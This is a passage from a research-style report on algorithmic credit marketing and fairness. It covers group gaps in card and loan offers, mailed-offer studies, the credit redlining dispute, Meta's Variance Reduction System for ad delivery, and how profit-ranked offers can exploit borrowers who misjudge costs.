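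Noise also raises the scores of customers who would otherwise score poorly, but this seldom gets them a good offer, because marketers usually choose people from the top of the ranking.

Data bought from outside the bank may widen the gap. *Data Deserts and Black Boxes* (Neumann, Tucker and colleagues, 2024) examines how well data brokers profile people. According to a summary by Sapiezynski (2024), one of the researchers, five field tests and data from 15 brokers showed that better-off people were more likely to have a profile and more likely to have an accurate one. In some cases there is too little data to make any useful prediction, a problem that *Algorithmic exclusion* (Tucker, 2023) argues is widespread.

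### Ranking by profit

Gaps in who receives offers can appear even if every prediction is accurate. Suppose men and women are equally likely to respond to a card letter, at 4%, but women at this bank earn less and borrow less on their cards. A man's card brings in €200 and a woman's €120. If each letter costs €5, the bank can expect to gain €3 from writing to a man and lose €0.20 from writing to a woman, so it writes only to the men. It can do this without data on sex, because income and card balances are enough.

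Gillis (2022) calls such data "biased world" inputs in *The Input Fallacy*, a law review article on how algorithms price credit. These inputs measure people's circumstances correctly, but those circumstances may result from discrimination, for example in pay.

When a bank ranks customers by profit to market an expensive loan, the group with less wealth may instead receive more offers. The most profitable borrowers may be those with no savings, who borrow repeatedly and pay late fees.

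### An invented bank

These causes can combine at one bank. For example, a hypothetical lender might have 100,000 customers from two ethnic groups, A and B, and use models with no data on ethnicity. In one month, it offers a low-rate card to 10,000 people and a high-cost loan to 6,500.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | 80,000 | 20,000 |
| Offers of the low-rate card | 9,000 | 1,000 |
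| Offers of the high-cost loan | 4,000 | 2,500 |

Group B makes up 20% of the customers but receives 10% of the card offers and 38% of the loan offers. Earlier card campaigns may have missed people in group B, the bank may have less data on them, and their smaller savings may make them more profitable as borrowers on the expensive loan. This can happen without anyone at the bank intending it, and the totals alone do not show which cause produced it.

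The two rows also need to be read differently, because more contact is not always better. *Signed Exposure* (2026) treats a contact as partly a benefit and partly a burden, depending on how likely the recipient is to welcome it. It then separates the question of who gets contacted from that of who receives unwanted contact.

Suppose the bank offers the high-cost loan to 100 of every 1,000 customers in each group, and 60% of recipients in group A and 80% in group B don't want it. Group A then receives 60 unwanted offers per 1,000 customers and group B receives 80. To bring group B down to 60, the bank would have to contact only 75 of every 1,000 customers in that group. It can't equalise both the contact rate and the rate of unwanted offers if the groups differ in how many recipients want the loan.

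### The input fallacy

Gillis uses the term "input fallacy" for the belief that problems involving ethnicity can be solved by controlling what goes into a model. In her view, checking inputs made more sense when people set loan terms using a few known facts, but it fails when an algorithm combines many variables.

Deleting race or sex from the data does not remove the information if other variables can predict it. Gillis used Boston mortgage applications with more than 40 variables to predict whether each applicant was older than the local median, without using age. The AUC was 0.84 for age and 0.9 for marital status. She notes that this ability to infer a characteristic matters most when the characteristic itself helps to predict default, as age may do through future income. Better data then make the characteristic easier to reconstruct. But if race matters only as a stand-in for wealth,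 better data on wealth should make race less useful to the model.

Deleting the characteristic can also widen the gap. In Gillis's example, ability is spread equally across groups, but minority students face discrimination in college admissions. Suppose half the people in each group are reliable borrowers. Among the majority, 80% of reliable people and 20% of the others went to college. Discrimination halves these figures for the minority, to 40% and 10%.

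College graduates are then equally reliable in both groups, at 80%. But among people who didn't attend college, 20% of the majority and 40% of the minority are reliable, since many able minority students never got a place. A model that ignores group and learns mostly from the majority will apply the 20% figure to everyone who didn't attend. It will estimate that 35% of the minority are reliable, when the true figure is 50%. A model that takes group into account can estimate the rate correctly for both groups.

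A bank could also delete proxies, but it is hard to decide which variables to remove because a combination of harmless-looking ones can reveal more than an obvious proxy such as a postcode. The bank could instead allow only an approved list of traditional variables, but these can also disadvantage minorities. Gillis points out that conventional credit scores reflect mortgage payments but not timely rent payments, and minorities are more likely to rent. A list that excluded rent payments would preserve that disadvantage.

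Gillis doesn't conclude that models should always include protected characteristics. When she added race to one model's inputs, it predicted fewer defaults by white borrowers, which would have widened the gap between them and other borrowers. Her default rates are partly simulated, so her figures illustrate her argument rather than measure real lending.

Other evidence is mixed. In *Algorithmic Tradeoffs in Fair Lending* (2025), leaving out protected characteristics produced smaller gaps between groups than the baseline model, and smaller losses ($154,000 against $180,000). Blattner and Nelson found that including protected characteristics in credit scores brings little benefit, and they cite earlier research showing that typical scoring variables do not act as proxies for race.

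In the Mastercard workshop, adding sex, age and ethnicity raised the share of new spenders the model found from 37% to 40% in one industry. But the model also flagged more people, and a smaller share of them were new spenders. A bank therefore has to test what happens in its own data, and for that it needs to know or estimate each customer's sex, age and ethnicity.

*Algorithmic Discrimination and Input Accountability Under the Civil Rights Acts* defends checking a model's inputs and proposes a statistical test for each one, drawn from American employment discrimination law. It warns that policies focused on outputs may themselves discriminate or involve corrections that courts would reject. This is a fair warning about how to correct a gap between groups, but a bank that checks only its inputs may never discover one.

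### When the difference is real

Some gaps between groups have innocent explanations. A bank that offers mortgages to more 35-year-olds than 75-year-olds is probably responding to demand. AIhub's *a principled approach for data bias mitigation* (2026) makes the general point that an expert may judge a difference to be a genuine social pattern, in which case equal rates would be the wrong target.

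Blattner and Nelson calculate that making credit scores equally precise for all groups would close up to half of the gap in mortgage approval rates. The rest of the gap has other causes, including differences in actual default risk. They also cite evidence that recessions affect the earnings of minority and low-income workers more, which may make their defaults harder to predict however good the data is.

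For marketing, the best way to tell a model's error from a real difference in response is to contact some people at random. In Elena's case, the bank could write to 1,000 randomly chosen customers like her for €5,000. If 10% respond, it earns €20,000 and learns that the model was wrong. If only 2% respond, it earns €4,000 and learns that the model was right, at a net cost of €1,000.

Contacting customers at random also helps to check uplift models. Persson, Bakker and colleagues show in *Detecting and Mitigating Group Bias in Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2026) that these models can misstate the average effect on a group even when trained on data from a randomised experiment. Adding the group as an input or training a separate model for each group does not necessarily solve this.

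One test compares the model's average predicted effect of contacting a group with the effect measured in an experiment, in which the company contacts randomly chosen members and leaves out the rest. If the model predicts that a letter raises sign-ups in group B by 1 percentage point and the experiment shows 3, the model is wrong. If the experiment also shows 1, people in group B really do respond less. Persson and colleagues caution against simply subtracting the measured error, because in small groups much of it may be chance.

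A bank can use repayment records to test claims about risk. If customers in group B default less often than customers in group A with the same risk score, the score overstates group B's risk relative to group A's. To check this near the cut-off, the bank has to lend to some people just below it.

Checking whether customers' needs explain a gap in offers requires comparing similar customers. *Discriminating Credit Algorithms* (Gillis, 2020) proposes asking whether a gap comes from differences that the law or the regulator considers legitimate. The invented bank could count how many of the 2,500 people in group B who received the high-cost loan offer met its criteria for the low-rate card. If 1,500 did, and customers in group A with similar finances mostly received the card, need and risk cannot explain the difference. If almost none did, the difference in offers may reflect a difference in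 finances, though the bank should still check whether the card's criteria measure risk equally well in both groups.

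## What have studies found about who is shown which credit offers?

The invented bank can look up who received its low-rate card and who received its high-cost loan. Outside researchers can't, so they either collect the offers mailed to people's homes or buy online ads and record who the platform shows them to. Studies of mailed card offers measure credit marketing directly. Most tests of online advertising used ads for housing, jobs or colleges, so they can only suggest what happens with ads for loans and cards.

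### Card offers in the post

Mintel, a market research company, recruits American households to hand over a month of their post. *Race, Ethnicity, and Credit Card Marketing* (Firestone, 2011) used this collection to study card offers from five large lenders. The data covered 78,156 people in 41,470 households between August 2009 and October 2010. They included each household's race, income and education, the terms of every offer and, for about three-quarters of the people, their credit records. Post is useful evidence because the lender alone decides whether to send a letter, whereas the amount of credit people hold also depends on how much they ask for.

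Black people were 54% as likely as the whole sample to receive an offer from any of the five lenders, and Hispanic people were 75% as likely. The types of card offered also differed. The table gives the share of people who received at least one offer of each type in a month.

| Type of card | Everyone | Black people | Hispanic people |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fee, no rewards | 4% | 2% | 3% |
| No fee, rewards | 19% | 8% | 12% |
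| Fee and rewards | 6% | 3% | 4% |
| Fee, no rewards | 2% | 3% | 3% |

Lenders aim cards with a fee and no rewards mainly at people with damaged credit records. Offers for these cards were the only type that Black and Hispanic people received more often than the sample as a whole.

Income and credit history explain part of the gap. When Firestone compared people with similar incomes, education, credit scores and debts, the odds of receiving an offer were 27% lower for Black people and 17% lower for Hispanic people. Comparing odds makes the gaps look slightly larger than they are. If 30% of comparable people receive an offer, 27% lower odds mean that about 24% of Black people receive one. After the same adjustments, Black people were less likely to be offered each type of card, including those with a fee and no rewards, so the raw figures for fee cards are weak evidence of steering.

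The gap for Black people was statistically significant at four of the five lenders, and the gap for Hispanic people was significant at two. The lender with no significant gap for either group was also the only one that sold cards with a fee and no rewards.

Firestone found that accounting for local unemployment, falling house prices and the distance to the lender's nearest branch barely changed the results. Another possible explanation is that banks write more often to people who already have an account with them, and fewer Black and Hispanic people have bank accounts. In households earning $15,000 to $20,000, 39% of Hispanic people had no account, compared with 18% of others. But the gap in card offers was about as large in households earning over $50,000, where the difference in account ownership is small.

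Firestone couldn't rule out some explanations because he had less information than lenders do. Industry experts told him that lenders first screen out most people (over 90% of Americans, at one lender), then rank the rest by predicted response, credit risk and profit, sometimes using hundreds of variables. He couldn't see who was already a customer or who had opted out of offers. If Black people opted out more often, part of the gap would reflect their own choice.

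The experts thought it unlikely that any lender put race into its models, given the legal risk. That is plausible, but a model can produce such a gap without using race. The study is also old and covers a period just after the financial crisis, when card mailings were at a historic low. The journal version, published under the same title (Firestone 2014), reports the same two gaps.

Economists Hong Ru and Antoinette Schoar used Mintel's collection to compare offers by income and education. Their data covered about 4,000 households a month from March 1999 to February 2011 and just over a million mailings, according to *Educated People Get Better Credit Cards Offers, Study Finds*. The Independent's *How your junk mail can show if you're rich or poor* reports that poorer and less educated households tended to receive offers with low introductory rates. Whether those cards cost these households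 more depends on the later fees and on how they use the cards.

US lending law does not treat education as a protected characteristic, so a lender may sort people by it. Education alone would also be a weak proxy for race. In Firestone's sample, 36% of all people and 30% of Black people lived in a household headed by a college graduate.

### The dispute over credit card redlining

Redlining means treating whole areas, often Black neighbourhoods, as too risky to lend in. Cohen-Cole argued in his 2008 paper *Credit Card Redlining* that card issuers do something similar. He compared the credit lines of people with similar credit scores in different neighbourhoods and concluded that the differences came mainly from issuers' decisions, not customers' demand. He did not study the offers people received.

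A Federal Reserve study of 285,780 people's credit reports found that each additional percentage point of Black residents in a neighbourhood was associated with $123 less available credit, according to The New York Sun's *Credit Cards Offer Less Credit in Black Neighborhoods, Federal Reserve Study Says*. The study estimated that moving someone from a neighbourhood that was 80% white to one that was 80% Black would reduce their available credit by $7,357.

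Brevoort (2009), in *Credit Card Redlining Revisited*, repeated Cohen-Cole's analysis with the same credit records at the Federal Reserve Board. He found that Cohen-Cole's calculation of available credit dropped about 135,000 records of people with no cards or other revolving credit. Cohen-Cole also lost over 40,000 people, mostly in rural areas or beside large bodies of water, because his method could not match them to a neighbourhood. For someone living by a lake, the coordinates in the credit record could fall in the water, more than a mile from the point that the census used for the same area. Together, these choices increased the reported effect by more than 25%.

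Neighbourhood income mattered far more. When Brevoort compared neighbourhoods with similar incomes, the loss of $7,357 became a gain of $207, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. In other versions of the analysis, people with low credit scores appeared to have more credit in Black neighbourhoods than similar people elsewhere, while people with high scores appeared to have less.

Brevoort pointed out that the total credit someone holds depends partly on how many cards they choose to have, so it can't isolate the lender's decision. Credit scores are also a poor measure for judging whether limits are fair, because they are calculated partly from credit limits and balances. Brevoort did not conclude that card issuers ignore race.

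Cohen-Cole defended his finding of redlining in credit limits in *Modern Redlining in Historical Context* (2010), a post on the blog Credit Slips, and said the Federal Reserve had tried hard to prevent the paper's release. *The Review of Economics and Statistics* published his paper in 2011 together with a reply by Brevoort (2011), who still found that the evidence of redlining disappeared after accounting for neighbourhood income. On credit limits, Brevoort has the better argument, because adding one obvious control to the same data removed the effect.

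Firestone's figures on offers sent by post are harder to dismiss in this way, because he took account of each neighbourhood's income. At three of the five lenders, people living where minorities were the majority were still 21% to 26% less likely to receive an offer, whatever their own race. But these neighbourhoods might also differ in ways that he did not measure.

### Offers inside banking apps

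Researchers can collect mailed credit offers from willing households, but an offer in a banking app appears on one customer's screen and may be gone the next day. Outsiders can buy test advertisements on social media but not in a banking app, where the space belongs to the bank. The studies of post and social media therefore do not cover the channel for which banks are building their newest models. The published papers on the models at Revolut, PayPal and Capital One give no results by sex or ethnicity.

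Outside researchers could in principle test who is shown which offers by having volunteers with similar finances at the same bank record every offer they see for several months, then comparing the results. They would need many volunteers, because the bank's model may also respond to small differences in payments and browsing. The bank already logs which offers each customer sees, so it could run a much better test in an afternoon.

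### The paired-ad method

Online advertising is easier to test because anyone can buy an ad, but it is hard to separate the platform's choices from everything else that affects who sees the ad. If 60% of the people who see a credit card ad are men, the bank may have targeted men, more men may have been online that day, or other advertisers may have outbid the bank for women.

Researchers test whether a platform affects who sees an ad by running two ads at the same time with the same audience and budget. Suppose a researcher advertises a savings account and a credit card to the same 30,000 people, half of them women. Both ads compete with the same rival advertisers for the same users. If women make up 50% of the people who see the savings ad but only 38% of those who see the card ad, the difference must come from how the platform treats the two ads. The method doesn't show why the platform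 treats them differently. It may have predicted, perhaps correctly, that men were more likely to click on the card ad.

Finding out the race of the people who saw an ad takes an additional step, because Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, does not report it to advertisers. Meta does report roughly where those people live. Researchers therefore take names and addresses from US voter records that list race, and build an audience from, say, Black people in one set of cities and white people in another. They then use the reported locations to work out how many people of each race saw the ad.

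In 2019, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues were the first to control for outside influences in this way. They found that Facebook delivered housing and job ads unevenly by race and sex even when the advertiser had chosen a balanced audience. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann adapted the method to college ads in *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024). In the United States, Black students make up 25% of students at for-profit colleges but 14% at public ones, and graduates of for-profit colleges may do worse financially.

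Imana and colleagues paired three for-profit colleges with public ones that offered similar opportunities. All six had online, part-time courses and admitted about half of their applicants or more. In one pair, 79% of students at the for-profit Strayer University were Black, compared with 7% at Colorado State University. When the ads used neutral images, Meta showed the for-profit ad to relatively more Black users, and the difference was statistically significant for two of the three pairs. The gap grew when the ads used the kind of images the colleges use themselves. Meta also showed ads for three other colleges that had faced legal scrutiny to relatively more Black people than it showed ads for public colleges.

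This evidence resembles steering in lending, though it doesn't concern credit. Two products look alike to the person who sees the ad, but one tends to be worse, and the platform shows that one more often to one group. A credit version could pair a low-rate card with a high-fee card open to the same applicants.

### How Meta corrects the delivery of ads

In 2016, ProPublica revealed that Facebook let housing advertisers exclude African Americans. Investigations of the platform's advertising led the US government to sue Meta, Facebook's parent company, in June 2022. The government alleged that Meta's algorithms relied partly on protected characteristics to decide who saw housing ads. Meta settled and, according to the Justice Department's summary of the case, paid a penalty of $115,054, then the maximum under the Fair Housing Act.

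Meta also agreed to stop offering Special Ad Audiences for housing ads. This tool picked out users who resembled an advertiser's existing customers, and an outside audit had found that it still produced skewed audiences. Meta announced in *Updating Special Ad Audiences for housing, employment, credit advertisers* (Cormican, 2022) that it would withdraw the tool for credit and job ads too.

The settlement's most unusual requirement was a new system to correct ad delivery, which Meta launched in January 2023 as the Variance Reduction System (VRS). Inman's *Facebook announces new system to avoid housing ad discrimination* (2023) reported Meta's announcement that it would extend the system to employment and credit ads. The settlement covered only housing, so the extension to credit ads is voluntary.

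Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, explain how the system works. It first needs a benchmark, which it takes from the eligible audience: the users who match the advertiser's criteria and have seen any ad on Meta in the past 30 days. It counts the ads these users saw in that period and works out each group's share. It then compares these shares with the shares of the advertisement's own impressions, an impression being one display of an ad to one person:

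variance = ½ × Σ |eligible share − delivered share|

One measure sums over men and women, and another sums over Black, Hispanic, white and other users. For example, suppose men account for 55% of the benchmark but 70% of a card ad's impressions. The variance is ½ × (0.15 + 0.15) = 0.15, so 15% of the impressions would have to move from men to women to match the benchmark. Meta takes users' sex from their profiles and estimates their race from surname and postcode, which introduces errors.

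When the variance is too high, the system changes the advertiser's bids. Each time Meta can show someone an ad, it runs an auction, and the ad with the highest total value wins:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that a person will do what the advertiser wants, such as click the ad. Suppose a bank bids $20 to show its card ad, which has a quality score of 0.05, and the best rival ad has a total value of 0.30. Meta predicts a 1.5% chance that David will click, so the card ad's total value is 20 × 0.015 + 0.05 = 0.35, and David sees it. Meta predicts a 1% chance for Elena, so the total is 0.25, and she sees the rival ad. If VRS multiplies the bid for Elena by 1.5, the total becomes 30 × 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.35, and she sees the card ad too.

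VRS doesn't receive Elena's sex or race. Its model predicts whether a higher or lower bid will reduce the gap from the latest measurement of the variance and an embedding that summarises her. It can therefore only work if the embedding carries information about her group. The same kind of leakage lets a marketing model treat women and men differently, but VRS uses it to treat them more alike. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) makes the related point that if the system reaches its goal, the result is the same as if it had used the protected characteristics directly.

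### Does the system work for credit ads?

Imana, Shen and colleagues tested VRS from outside in 36 experiments, running the same ad once with the system and once without. The six ads were for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product. Each ran for 24 hours on a $20 budget and received about 1,500 impressions on average. The researchers switched VRS on by declaring the ads as housing ads. To stop the two versions from bidding against each other, they used separate, similar audiences of 30,000 North Carolina voters. Rival advertisers may have competed harder for one audience than the other, which weakens the comparison slightly, so the researchers repeated each test with three audiences.

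Eighteen of the experiments, half of the total, measured race. Without VRS, the variance exceeded 10% in all of them, including those with the financial and insurance ads. With VRS, it fell below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. The system had less to correct for gender, because most ads had already reached men and women in nearly the right proportions.

The improvement may have been smaller than it looked. Meta doesn't publish its benchmark for an individual ad, so the researchers estimated it by averaging the results of their own ads with VRS, which made those ads likely to come out close to the benchmark. For the same reason, the results for the financial ad suggest, but do not prove, that Meta's ordinary delivery can skew such ads by race.

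A smaller test concerned credit more directly. The researchers expected Meta to show the hair product ad mainly to Black women. They ran it under different declarations, again with three audiences. The results do not depend on the estimated benchmark.

| How the researchers declared the ad | Share of Black users among those shown it |
|---|---|
| No special category | 60–65% |
| Credit or employment | 55–60% |
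| Housing | 43–44% |

Declaring the ad as credit moved the share by about 5 points, compared with nearly 20 for housing. Meta appears to apply a much weaker correction to credit ads, although it has described the system as the same for all declared categories. A bank therefore cannot assume that Meta evens out delivery when an ad is declared as credit. But the test used only one ad, for a hair product, so it shows how Meta treated the credit label and not how it delivers real loan ads.

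Across the 36 experiments, VRS also reduced the number of people who saw an ad by 9.82% on average and raised the cost of reaching 1,000 people by 12.02%. In four of six tests with the hair product ad, fewer people in both groups saw it. This is levelling down, which means making outcomes more equal by making the better-off group worse off without helping the other. If this happened with a useful offer, such as a cheap card, both groups would have fewer chances to hear about it.

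Imana and colleagues showed how to avoid this cost by splitting the same $20 equally among four campaigns, one each for Black women, Black men, white women and white men. In most tests, this reached more people in every group than VRS did, and at a lower cost per person. Most advertisers could not use this method because they do not know the race of the people in their audience, but Meta could estimate race, as it already does for VRS.

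### Weaknesses of the compliance measure

Meta and the Justice Department agreed on targets for housing ads. Among ads with at least 1,000 impressions, 91.7% must have a variance of no more than 10% by sex, and 81% must have a variance of no more than 10% by estimated race. The outside reviewer, the consulting firm Guidehouse, verified that Meta met its targets between May and August 2024. Meta chooses the reviewer with the government's consent and pays for the review, which relies on totals that Meta supplies.

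Imana and colleagues identified three ways to meet the targets without giving more people fair access to an offer. One is to show an ad repeatedly to the same people, because the targets count impressions rather than people. If Meta shows an ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, the ad has zero variance from a benchmark of half men and half women.

The targets also weight every ad equally, whatever its size, so Meta could miss the limit for race on the largest 19% of ads and still comply. The researchers used political ads as a stand-in because Meta publishes data on them. In their sample of about 33,000, the largest 19% received 78.9% of all impressions. There is no evidence that Meta leaves out large ads on purpose, but the reviewer is not required to check.

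The targets do not stop Meta from levelling down. *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (2025), by the US technology and civil rights non-profit Upturn, also criticises this weakness.

The benchmark starts from the audience that the advertiser chose, so VRS corrects Meta's choices within that audience but not the advertiser's choice of audience. Suppose a bank uploads a list of customers who are 80% men because its propensity model favours them. If men and women on the list see ads equally often, an ad that reaches 80% men has a variance of zero.

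Court oversight of Meta was due to last until 27 June 2026, according to the Justice Department. It is unclear whether Meta has kept the same targets for housing ads since then. The targets never applied to credit, so credit ads lost no formal protection when oversight ended.

In January 2025, Meta widened its US credit category to cover all financial products and services, according to its *Ads and Commerce*. Meta's *Discriminatory Practices* still requires US financial advertisers to declare this category and use only approved targeting options. These rules restrict how a bank selects its audience but don't limit how unevenly Meta may deliver the ad within that audience.

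## When does a targeted offer exploit the customer?

Studies of post and online ads count who receives an offer, but a card with a low introductory rate can save one household money and leave another in debt. Calling an offer exploitative takes evidence about the lender's profit and about what happened to the customer. A targeted offer exploits a customer if it meets two conditions:

- The lender earns more from the offer because the customer misjudges its cost or has no good alternative.
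- The customer ends up worse off than if the bank had not made the offer.

Suppose Ana borrows €500 at 35% to repair the car she drives to work. If she understood the cost and would otherwise have lost her job, she is better off, and the loan is not exploitative under the narrower definition used here. Some philosophers would still object if the bank charged 35% only because she had nowhere else to go. The narrower definition avoids that dispute, and a bank can check it against its own records. If Ana instead expected to repay within a month, took a year and could have done without the loan, the loan meets both conditions for exploitation. The definition doesn't depend on the bank's intentions, so offers chosen by a ranking model can exploit customers without anyone planning it.

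### Profiting from mistaken beliefs

The economists Paul Heidhues and Botond Kőszegi have worked out how a lender can profit from customers who are wrong about their own future behaviour. In the model that Heidhues and Kőszegi (2010) present in *Exploiting Naïvete about Self-Control*, a borrower receives an amount c and repays q in the first period and r in the second. Repaying has a cost k, which rises faster as the payment grows. When she signs, she values the loan at

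c − k(q) − k(r)

When the first payment falls due, she gives the later payment less weight and chooses the option with the lowest value of

k(q) + β · k(r), where β < 1

The lower β is, the more she wants to put off paying. Her mistake is overestimating her β.

A numerical version shows how this leads to a bad contract. Suppose that repaying x euros has a cost of x²/200, β is 0.8, and competing lenders just break even at an interest rate of zero. A borrower who knows her own weakness signs up for a loan of €200 with two fixed payments of €100. A borrower who overrates her self-control accepts a contract that lends her €225 and lets her choose between two ways to repay:

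| | First payment | Second payment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| What she expects to do | €150 | €0 | €150 |
| What she does | €100 | €125 | €225 |

She thinks she will repay only €150 of the €225, so the contract looks generous. But when the first payment falls due, the second option is just tempting enough that she puts off €50 and pays €125 later, so the delay costs her €75. At signing she valued the contract at €112.50, compared with €100 for the fixed loan, but it is actually worth about €97 to her. With a β of 0.5, the best contract for the lender would be worth only €50 to her.

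Competition does not protect her, because she believes the flexible contract is better and will turn down a rival's fixed loan. Her loss is also the same however much she overrates her self-control, because anyone who overrates it even slightly gets the same contract. In this example, the borrower is always worse off than with the fixed loan, but she is worse off than with no loan only if β is below about 0.41. Whether a contract like this meets the second condition therefore depends on what she would have done without it.

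Heidhues and Kőszegi see the same structure in ordinary credit cards, which cost nothing for a month but charge interest on every purchase if the customer leaves even $1 unpaid. They find that banning large penalties for small delays can make borrowers better off. Opponents of the US Credit CARD Act of 2009, which restricted some of these charges, warned that it would reduce lending. Lending also falls in Heidhues and Kőszegi's model, but this is a gain there because borrowers who underestimate the cost borrow too much.

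The model leaves out default, so it can't be used to estimate how many borrowers end up in serious trouble. It also assumes that people overrate their self-control. There is some evidence that this kind of impatience matters. *Present biased preferences and credit card borrowing* (2010) matched people's choices between sooner and later payments of real money with their credit reports. It found that people who leaned strongly towards immediate money were more likely to have card debt, and had more of it, than others with similar incomes and access to credit.

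### What changes when the bank can tell who makes mistakes

A bank with behavioural profiles can make a different offer to customers who make costly mistakes. *Naïveté-Based Discrimination* (Heidhues and Kőszegi, 2017) illustrates this with a monopoly bank that sells accounts with overdrafts. Suppose a quarter of its customers overdraw by $2 more than the rest. If the bank has to treat everyone alike, it charges 50 cents per dollar overdrawn.

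Now suppose the bank learns who the heavy users are. If they overdraw because they value the convenience, the bank does best by dropping their overdraft fee to zero and charging them more for the account, which they are willing to pay. If they overdraw by accident, they won't pay extra for free overdrafts they don't expect to use. The bank therefore raises their overdraft fee to $2 per dollar, and their average loss rises from $1 to $4 each.

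Both groups overdraw often, so they look identical in the payment records. The same profile can lead to a better price for one customer and a worse one for another, depending on why they overdraw. Heidhues and Kőszegi acknowledge that direct evidence of companies targeting naive customers is limited, but argue that such targeting probably happens.

Customers who make mistakes also pay for other customers' perks. In *On the Welfare Costs of Naiveté in the US Credit-Card Market*, Heidhues and Kőszegi argue that profits from naive customers push card companies to set their visible prices below cost. Their rough calculation suggests that the resulting waste may be massive.

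### How a ranking by profit finds these customers

A bank can target people who pay a lot of interest and fees without a theory of self-control. Suppose two customers, Farid and Greta, each have a 3% chance of taking a new card if the bank contacts them. Farid pays his balance in full and would bring in €40 a year, mostly from the fees that shops pay. Greta would bring in €260 a year in interest and late fees.

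| | Farid | Greta |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of taking the card | 3% | 3% |
| Yearly income if the customer takes it | €40 | €260 |
| Expected income per contact | €1.20 | €7.80 |

A propensity model would rank Farid and Greta equally. If the bank instead multiplies each customer's chance of responding by the income it expects from them, as lifetime value models do over several years, Greta ranks far above Farid. Allowing for default risk narrows the gap but may not close it. If Greta is 5 percentage points more likely than Farid to default on €2,000 in a given year, her expected value per contact falls to €4.80, which is still four times his.

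Greta may have good reasons to pay €260. She might be spreading the price of a boiler over a year, knowing exactly what the credit costs. Or she might have meant to clear the balance every month and failed. The ranking formula treats these cases alike because it includes her expected payments but not what she herself expected to pay. Her rank doesn't prove that the bank is exploiting customers like her, but it is a reason to check what happens to them.

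### Who received cards with hidden costs

Ru and Schoar used mailed card offers to test whether lenders treat customers differently according to how well they are likely to understand the terms. The 2020 version of their study, *Do credit card companies screen for behavioural biases?*, covers more than 1.3 million offers sent to American households between 1999 and 2016. The main analysis uses 849,672 offers and stops in 2007, before the financial crisis.

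Software converted scanned letters into text and recorded where each term appeared, its type size, and how difficult the language was. Ru and Schoar then compared offers to people with different levels of education, their stand-in for financial knowledge, adjusting for income, age, household composition, state and card company. The table compares people with a postgraduate degree with those who did not finish high school.

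| Feature of the offer | Average | Difference for the most educated |
|---|---|---|
| Late fee | $33.19 | $0.65 lower |
| Fee for exceeding the limit | $30.16 | $1.18 lower |
| Penalty interest rate | 26.13% | 0.28 points lower |
| Low introductory rate | 44% of offers | 4.8 points less likely |
| Late fee shown on the front pages | 6% of offers | 2.6 points more likely |

Less educated people received more offers with a low introductory rate and higher charges later. The back pages of their letters, which listed most of the costs, also used harder language. These patterns were strong for cards with introductory rates, which suit people who want to borrow, and weak or absent for cards with spending rewards.

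Ru and Schoar give two reasons to doubt that lenders delay charges to suit people who are short of money and prefer to pay later. Lenders that wanted to attract such customers would have no reason to hide the later charges. And among people with the same education, richer people and people with better credit scores received more offers with back-end costs, the opposite of what one would expect if the offers were meant for people short of money.

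Another test used increases in unemployment benefits, which make borrowers less likely to default after losing a job. In the year after a state raised its maximum benefits by at least 10%, introductory rates became about 19% more common and late fees rose by $0.91. Late fees rose more for less educated households. Ru and Schoar conclude that card companies know customers who misunderstand a card's costs are profitable but risky, and pursue them harder when the risk falls. Safer borrowers would also attract more competition, which could explain the introductory rates but less easily explains why the unattractive terms moved further back in the letter.

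The differences in price are small. Someone who paid late six times a year would pay about $4 more at the higher late fee. The letter's design could matter more if it leads people to choose a card they would otherwise refuse. The evidence on outright bad offers is suggestive at best. Less educated households more often received an offer that was worse on all 14 measured terms than another offer. But Ru and Schoar compared offers to similar households over a whole year, so some of the gap may reflect differences in timing or credit history.

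Their data support the first condition for exploitation better than the second, because they show which offers lenders sent to whom, but not which cards people took, what they paid or whether they would have been better off without the card.

### What happens after a credit limit increase

Researchers who run randomised experiments on credit limits track customers afterwards. *Consumption Response to Credit Expansions* (Aydın, 2022) reports the largest such experiment, at a bank in Turkey that had approved 45,307 cardholders for an automatic increase. The bank raised the limits of 32,624 of them at once and withheld the increase from the other 12,683 for nine months from September 2014, according to Aydın's trial registry entry. The average increase was $1,600, or 145% of a month's income.

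Customers borrowed 11 cents more per extra dollar of credit in the first quarter and 28 cents more by the third year. Even customers far below their old limit borrowed more. *The Effect of Personal Credit Card Limits on Card Use* (Çolak, 2025) also found that balances rose after limit increases in an emerging market, particularly at higher limits, though the study had no randomised comparison.

Borrowing more doesn't necessarily lead to trouble. Three years after the experiment began, the share of customers at least 90 days late was 0.11 percentage points higher in the group that got the early increase, according to the appendix to Aydın's paper. This difference is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The margin of error runs from about half a point lower to about three-quarters of a point higher, so the experiment rules out a large rise in defaults but not a small one.

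This result may not apply to every customer, because the bank had already screened out people with poor risk scores or past arrears and chosen those whose limit increase it expected to be profitable. The comparison group also became eligible for increases after nine months, and the gap in limits between the groups, adjusted for inflation, shrank from about 4,080 lira at that point to 755 lira after three years. The long-run figures therefore mostly measure the effect of getting more credit earlier.

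Customers in the Turkish experiment also tended to pay down their debts. In an earlier draft, *The Marginal Propensity to Consume Out of Liquidity*, Aydın (2015) reported that among those using more than 90% of their credit, average use fell to 60% within three months and only a very small group stayed at their limit.

In *Learning in the Limit*, Yin (2024) studied customers' beliefs through an experiment with a bank in China that planned to raise the credit limits of 17,000 cardholders. One group received the increase with the usual notice. Another received the same increase and a message explaining that the bank had picked them at random from customers with good credit scores. A third group had to wait 12 months for the increase.

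Over six months, customers who received the usual notice spent 0.37 yuan more for each extra yuan of credit and took on 0.15 yuan more unsecured debt. Those who knew that the selection was random increased their spending by 37% less. In a survey soon after the increase, customers with the usual notice had come to expect higher incomes and a lower risk of unemployment, while the others had not changed their expectations. Many people apparently took the higher limit as a sign that the bank knew something good about their future, which helps to explain the gap in spending.

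Customers at the Turkish bank would have been wrong to take a limit increase as a sign that their wages would rise. Aydın compared customers' wages over the one to three years after an increase and found no meaningful difference between those who had received one and those who had not. If the same is true elsewhere, some of the extra borrowing rests on a misreading of the bank's message, which would meet the first condition for exploitation. Yin's survey did not find that customers expected to default more often, and it can't show whether they later regretted the spending.

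### Signs of distress can prompt help or a sales message

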